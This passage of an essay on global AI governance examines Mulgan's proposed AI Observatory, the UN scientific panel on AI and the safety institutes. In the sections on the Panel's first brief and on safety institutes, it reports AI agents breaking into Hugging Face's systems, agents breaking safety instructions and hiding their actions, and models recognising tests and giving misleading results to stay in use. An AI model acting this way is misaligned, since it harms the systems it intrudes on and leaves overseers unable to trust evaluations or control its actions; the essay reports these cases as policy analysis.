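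Scientific rigour is also a problem, because assessments traditionally rely on peer-reviewed research, while AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. Companies also keep much of the newest evidence to themselves. The British-led international report on advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024, used some sources that had not been peer reviewed, but it had no means of using confidential data. A body that persuaded companies to share such data would have to consider whether they had withheld anything unfavourable.

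Governments disagree even about what such a report should cover. The British-led report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, and Ireland's representative dissented, finding its tone "excessively negative". Many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI. Covering the benefits too would please them but give governments more to disagree about.

Pouget and colleagues compare three existing bodies, each of which gives up something different:

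| | What governments do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Approve the summary line by line | Takes years and demands a lot from member states |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help set the scope, then approve the summary in less detail | Less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| UNSCEAR (atomic radiation) | Supply data and review drafts, without approving them | Suits a fairly stable science; only 31 countries sit on its committee |

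They recommend two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with its member states closely involved, and independent scientists based outside the UN would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. Trusted intermediaries could collect data from companies and remove confidential details before passing it on.

Mulgan foresaw some of the difficulty. The plan's contributions from citizens and rewards for whistleblowers would help gather information, but they wouldn't help governments agree on what it means. Whistleblowers are also a poor substitute for routine disclosure, because employees risk speaking out when they think something is wrong, and the Observatory would need ordinary test results too.

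Mulgan might also object to having two reports, because he and Siddarth thought the greatest danger was "multiple unconnected efforts", none with enough influence. But Pouget and colleagues want to connect the two through a formal agreement, shared advisers and regular meetings, which reduces the disagreement.

A better defence, which Mulgan does not make, is that the Observatory's six functions have different requirements. A database of incidents has to be updated quickly and needs information from companies, but governments don't have to agree on what each entry means. Developing policy options requires broad participation and can take longer. If separate teams did this work on separate timetables, one slow negotiation would not delay everything else. The annual report would still be hard to produce, because it was meant to be both quick and authoritative.

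### Rivalry between states

Teams and timetables won't help if the main powers refuse to join. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that cooperation is likely to be difficult because governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and no world authority can hold them to an agreement. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls on chips were undermining the prospects for cooperation. The institutions that might build trust are also weak. They have more members than their founders planned for, overlapping responsibilities and little ability to adapt.

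So far, countries have often agreed on principles for AI without agreeing on what the principles mean or putting them into practice. All members of the G20 support fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU takes this to mean banning face recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, but by the spring of 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice.

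They also doubt that anyone can copy the IPCC, which grew out of decades of cooperation between climate experts. AI has no such history. A new body might add to the confusion and weaken the authority of the existing ones. They would rather strengthen existing bodies, for instance by having the G20 ask the OECD, which already studies AI, for specific expert work. The G20 has done this before with international tax policy.

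Mulgan and Siddarth admit that winning acceptance for the Observatory "will not be easy". Their main reply is that no country benefits from out-of-control AI, just as none benefits from out-of-control pathogens. Mulgan's own complaint about BSL4 laboratories weakens that comparison. Every country has an interest in preventing a leak, yet that has not been enough to produce even a public register of the laboratories. Governments may fear a technology but be more afraid of falling behind a rival.

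Their stronger argument is that countries need shared knowledge to decide their own priorities, so China and the US could both use the Observatory's findings without agreeing on any policy. They would have to agree to much less than they would under an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Roberts and colleagues themselves consider a few specialised institutions more realistic than such an inspectorate. They also think that an expert body should develop common goals, and that a UN body would be desirable for this if it were feasible.

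Critics mainly doubt whether states would agree to create the Observatory. Starting it inside the OECD would avoid that obstacle but would make it less inclusive, because the OECD's 38 members are mostly wealthy and friendly to the West. Wherever the Observatory was based, rivalry between states would most harm the parts that depend on secret information. A government might welcome a shared study of AI and jobs but refuse to register an AI system that its army uses.

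### Expert bodies and public distrust

Even if governments created the Observatory, citizens might distrust it. The political scientist Michael Kenny and the economist Diane Coyle discussed the loss of trust in science in a December 2025 comment for *Nature*, which their institute, the Bennett School of Public Policy, summarises in *How to get science back into policymaking* (2025). They blame political attacks on science, but also "technocratic overreach" and widening social divides, which make evidence-based policy seem unresponsive to many people. They say scientists have also contributed by failing to acknowledge uncertainty, values and lived experience in policy debates.

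Larson and Bersoff (2025) dispute the diagnosis in *Science's big problem is a loss of influence*. They say that people still trust scientists highly, but that scientists cannot make themselves heard over the noise. A survey by Nature (2024) of around 400 science policy specialists provides some support, as 70 per cent said that governments do not routinely use scientific advice. These specialists have a professional interest in governments using more of it, so their answers should be discounted somewhat. Both accounts could be true. A government that ignores its scientists in private may still claim in public to be following them, and citizens will then blame experts for decisions the experts did not make.

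If the problem is that experts have too little influence, another expert body would add to the advice that governments already neglect. If the problem is that experts overreach, the Observatory's promise to leave decisions to governments helps, but Mulgan also wants some scientists to become ministers, which might look like the very thing people resent. He proposes making these scientists answer for their decisions, which addresses accountability, but a scientist in office could still ignore anything that doesn't appear in a dataset.

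Mulgan has a fuller answer on lived experience, because he has long wanted governments to draw on what citizens and frontline workers know. His later proposal, *Knowledge Twins* (2026), describes systems that would combine data, research evidence and forecasts with tacit knowledge, the practical understanding people gain from doing a job. He argues that when politicians promise lower crime or higher growth, voters expect them to show how they will achieve it, and expect to be able to "examine their homework".

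Openness of this kind would make it easier to catch experts who overstate what they know. It may do less for people who think the experts are studying the wrong thing. The Observatory might correctly report that AI had raised employment across a country, while people in a town that had just lost its call centre found the report useless or insulting. Publishing the calculations would not help them much. The working group on jobs would have to ask people in such places, before it began, what to measure, and report who lost out as well as the average effect.

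## AI governance since publication, and Mulgan's later judgement of it

In July 2023 Mulgan and colleagues wrote that no institution advised the world on both the risks and the opportunities of AI. The UN now has such an institution, though without several of the powers they wanted for the Observatory.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. An advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 had proposed it. According to a note published with the Observatory plan, Adam Day, head of the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre, referred to the plan in a 2024 book. So at least one person close to the UN knew of the plan, but this is not evidence that it influenced the Panel.

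In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members to the Panel from more than 2,600 applicants. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says their term runs until February 2029. Members serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. They elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and may add short briefs on urgent subjects. It cannot set rules or prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI.

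Governments approve the IPCC's findings but not the Panel's. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone agreed to protect the Panel from technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for big US technology firms.

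This independence made the Panel fast. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, and promises a comprehensive one in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). But governments can more easily ignore a text they have not negotiated. In February the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026). The US objection matters more than most would because the country has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to an estimate in the preliminary report (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

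The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may be too late to act by the time they have it. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and companies' codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

The first thematic brief tested how quickly the Panel could respond to events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Panel said the immediate cause was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can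 lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. No IPCC-style process could have produced the brief in a few months. However, the Panel published it unedited, and Oweke notes that the Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

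Leaving governments out has not kept the UN's scientific panel free of politics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's preliminary report defines AI in a way that hides the people who build it. The report describes AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio accepts that other parts of the report attribute harm to design and deployment decisions, but he thinks the definition will matter more because policymakers around the world will refer to it. He may exaggerate the influence of one sentence. Still, even a panel with no power to make recommendations had to decide how prominently to mention developers, and a reader could reasonably see that as a political choice.

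### The Observatory's six functions in late 2026

Another group of experts writes about a narrower subject, advanced AI. Its British-led report, which appeared in an interim version in 2024, is now called the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and two updates followed that year. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February. Bengio leads the report's authors and co-chairs the UN Panel.

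This is close to the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024, with Bengio as an informal link between the two. Pouget and colleagues had expected the UN's report to be the slower one, with governments closely involved. The UN instead chose an annual report by independent experts, so the two reports overlap more than they need to.

Several organisations do other parts of the Observatory's work. The OECD and the research group MIT FutureTech each run a tracker of AI incidents, and the UN Scientific Panel on AI cites both. Stanford University's AI Index and the research group Epoch AI publish figures on the industry, and were doing so before Mulgan's proposal or soon after it. The EU's AI Act provides for a database to register systems that it classes as high-risk.

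| Function in the 2023 plan | Who does the work in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Database of incidents | OECD and MIT FutureTech; the UN Panel has studied one incident in depth | A worldwide duty to report, including how companies trained and tested the system |
| Register of the most important systems | National and regional schemes, such as the EU's database | A global register, and common rules on outsiders' access to models |
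| Basic facts about the industry | Stanford's AI Index, Epoch AI, OECD | Much of what only the companies know |
| Studies of effects on jobs, health, media and so on | UN Panel, in seven subject areas | Clear conclusions on jobs; anything on military AI |
| Policy options and model laws | UNESCO offers policy tools tied to its own recommendation on ethics | A global body that drafts laws; the UN Panel may not prescribe policy |
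| Annual report with predictions | UN Panel and International AI Safety Report | Little, though the first full UN report is not due until 2027 |

People have built the parts of the Observatory that a group of experts can run using published research, but have made much less progress on the parts that require companies to hand over information or governments to accept a common rule. In 2023 Mulgan and colleagues wrote that Singapore already had a register, that Britain was considering one, and that such registers would at some point have to become global. They have not yet become global. The UN Panel calls the institutions for independent assessment of AI "embryonic".

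### Mulgan's explanation: a machine for distraction

Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, an essay of 20 August, blames the companies for the lack of progress. He starts from a contradiction in their position. To raise money, their leaders have to say that AI will transform the world. But if it will do even a fraction of what they say, private companies are hardly the best people to guide it. He thinks they deal with the contradiction in seven ways:

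1. They distract, by backing interesting but harmless work such as university ethics centres, or by promoting safety tests on models as an alternative to legislation.
2. They amplify the risk of human extinction in vague statements every few years. Mulgan again gives the 2015 open letter as an example.
3. They mystify, by describing AI as something close to magic.
4. They feint, by calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private. They also float radical ideas, such as a universal basic income, that they do not expect anyone to carry out.
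5. They co-opt governments, by getting their own people into key positions and keeping critics out.
6. They threaten to withdraw investment from any country that resists.
7. They block any institution that might challenge them, and offer committees, summits and expert panels in its place.

The list is useful for spotting tactics, but it is almost impossible to refute, because opposing a law counts as blocking, supporting it as feinting, and paying for research on it as distracting. To show that the companies had a strategy, Mulgan would need evidence, such as internal documents or testimony from former lobbyists, that they chose these activities for their political effect.

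Mulgan writes that some 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, and that the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. He links to no source for these figures. If the figures are right, they support his claim that the companies are far better organised than the public bodies they face. They are much weaker evidence about talk of extinction, because a company that never mentioned extinction would also pay lobbyists to fight expensive rules.

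Mulgan uses China as a counterexample, since it has passed increasingly elaborate AI laws and still produced DeepSeek, a cheap and capable model. He also says that Spain's AI supervisory agency is the only body regulating AI in the EU so far, which is wrong as a statement about the law. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office, and requires every member state to designate authorities for the rest. Mulgan may have had in mind that Spain's agency was the first that an EU government created specially for AI. Existing telecoms or data-protection authorities that take on AI duties are also regulators, though they may well have fewer specialists.

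### Have the AI safety institutes made a difference?

Mulgan's chief example of distraction is the summit that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Mulgan calls the institute's work important but says it covers a tiny fraction of the risks, and that such initiatives have had "little real-world impact". He adds that the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon.

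Besides testing models, the institute supplies the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and so has helped give governments a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong.

Decisions that the institute changed are harder to find. The clearest case of official testing affecting a release comes from the United States. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking.

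These interventions came before Mulgan's essay and count against a sweeping version of his claim. They also support his preference for public authority over advice, because the companies were responding to a government that could act against them. A testing institute without powers depends on such a government or on the company's goodwill.

The tests may also be getting less informative. The UN Scientific Panel on AI warns in its preliminary report that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and at giving misleading results that would help keep them in use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. This would be a reason to give the institutes more access and better methods, and also not to make their approval the only safeguard.

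### Does talk of extinction divert governments?

Mulgan's criticism of claims about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future, has become stronger since 2023. The Observatory plan said that "wild claims" about this risk had easily distracted politicians and the media. In 2026 he says that the companies cause this distraction deliberately.

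Mulgan never dismissed severe dangers as such. The 2023 plan illustrated the incident database with the example of AI helping someone create a dangerous pathogen, and it compared a likely arms race over AI with the nuclear one. Others made a similar distinction. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) warned against dismissing the nightmare scenarios, but also against letting them distract "strategically" from racist policing and other existing harms. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but that the movements most concerned with them receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

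Many of the people who give these warnings have little to gain from a distraction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter that listed human extinction among the possible risks. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns, so the companies are unlikely to have arranged the letter.

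Some of the people who give these warnings do address government's role. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, and told the Council that it faced an unprecedented threat. Mulgan could have made the same complaint about the companies. The UN Panel's September brief also reviewed practical measures, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, both of which were in the Observatory plan. Mulgan's criticism of the 2015 letter, that it asked for safety without saying how to get it, does not apply to work of this kind.

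People who sincerely warn of extinction are not deliberately distracting anyone, but an executive could still repeat Hinton's warning at a hearing on face recognition to change the subject. Even if everyone involved means well, a parliament with time for only one AI bill may address extinction and leave copyright alone. Mulgan doesn't measure how legislators have divided their time, so the claim that extinction displaces other issues remains unproven. The UN Panel is a small piece of evidence against that claim. Although Bengio co-chairs the panel, its preliminary report gives a great deal of space to sexual deepfakes, children's safety and the poor performance of AI in most languages.

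### Whether shared knowledge was the right place to start

Mulgan counts expert panels among the things that industry prefers to real institutions, a criticism that could apply to his own proposal. The Observatory was to be an assembly of experts, and he and his co-authors recommended it partly because it was a step "the world could agree on now". Countries and companies agree most easily to things that demand little of them, so they could easily use such a body as an excuse for doing nothing more.

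The 2023 plan anticipated some of this. It criticised the UN for creating many committees and panels with grand titles and little effect, and it called shared knowledge necessary for regulation, which does not imply that regulation would follow. The Observatory would also have kept a register, set rules for access to models and rewarded whistleblowers. A panel does none of these things, and nobody has built these parts at the global level. On this evidence, Mulgan's proposed order was reasonable but incomplete, because it included nothing to make governments take the next step. They could have agreed at the start, for example, that the Panel's second annual report would trigger a vote on compulsory incident reporting.

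Mulgan's newer suspicion also goes too far. The US government probably would not have denounced the UN Panel as an overreach if it had thought the Panel harmless. A regulator that wanted to act on the Hugging Face incident would find the Panel's brief more useful than an account from OpenAI. In the August essay, Mulgan sees a good case for companies testing each other's models if there is a "public backstop". Expert panels are likewise worth having if someone with legal powers has to respond to them.

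### Designing institutions and knowledge twins

Mulgan has kept working on how to design better public institutions. In February 2025, Project Syndicate published his *Building the Next Generation of Public Institutions*, which it describes as being about agile, flexible and trustworthy ways of governing. His most detailed recent proposal, from September 2026, extends the idea of synthesis in *When Science Meets Power*. He wants every ministry, agency or major programme to maintain a "knowledge twin", a public account of its beliefs about cause and effect and the results it expects from its actions.

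The first step would be to choose the questions. Mulgan's example is a 2015 Dutch exercise in which the public submitted 11,700 questions for science to answer and the organisers grouped them into 140. Officials would then gather data, build models, and add research findings and the practical knowledge of people who do the work. Government-run large language models would help combine all this into readable text. Finally, the ministry would compare its expectations with what happened and correct the twin.

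Suppose a ministry promises that free training will help office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Its twin would state how many people the ministry expects to finish the course, how many of them it expects to find work within a year, and which studies support the estimates. It might also record a warning from job-centre staff that employers in some towns do not recognise the certificate. A year later, linked education and tax records, which Britain already has, would show how many trainees were earning more, and a critic could see which assumption had failed.

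This puts the separation of facts from values into practice, because the ministry would have to publish its forecast apart from its reasons for wanting the result. Mulgan says economics already works somewhat like this, since governments share their forecasts and have to persuade the markets that they know what they are doing. The main weakness is that, while investors can punish a finance ministry for implausible figures within hours, nobody has similar power over a ministry that publishes a vague account of social care. Parliament or an independent auditor would have to insist on the detail.

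The reliance on language models creates another difficulty, given what Mulgan had written two weeks earlier about companies capturing governments. If a ministry rents its model from one of those companies, the company will have some influence over how the ministry sums up evidence, including evidence on AI. A government could reduce this influence by running an open model on its own computers and publishing the sources behind each claim, though this would be harder for poorer countries. The UN Panel's preliminary report mentions a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the Panel's later brief of November 2026, sensibly recommends that countries test systems with questions written by native speakers.
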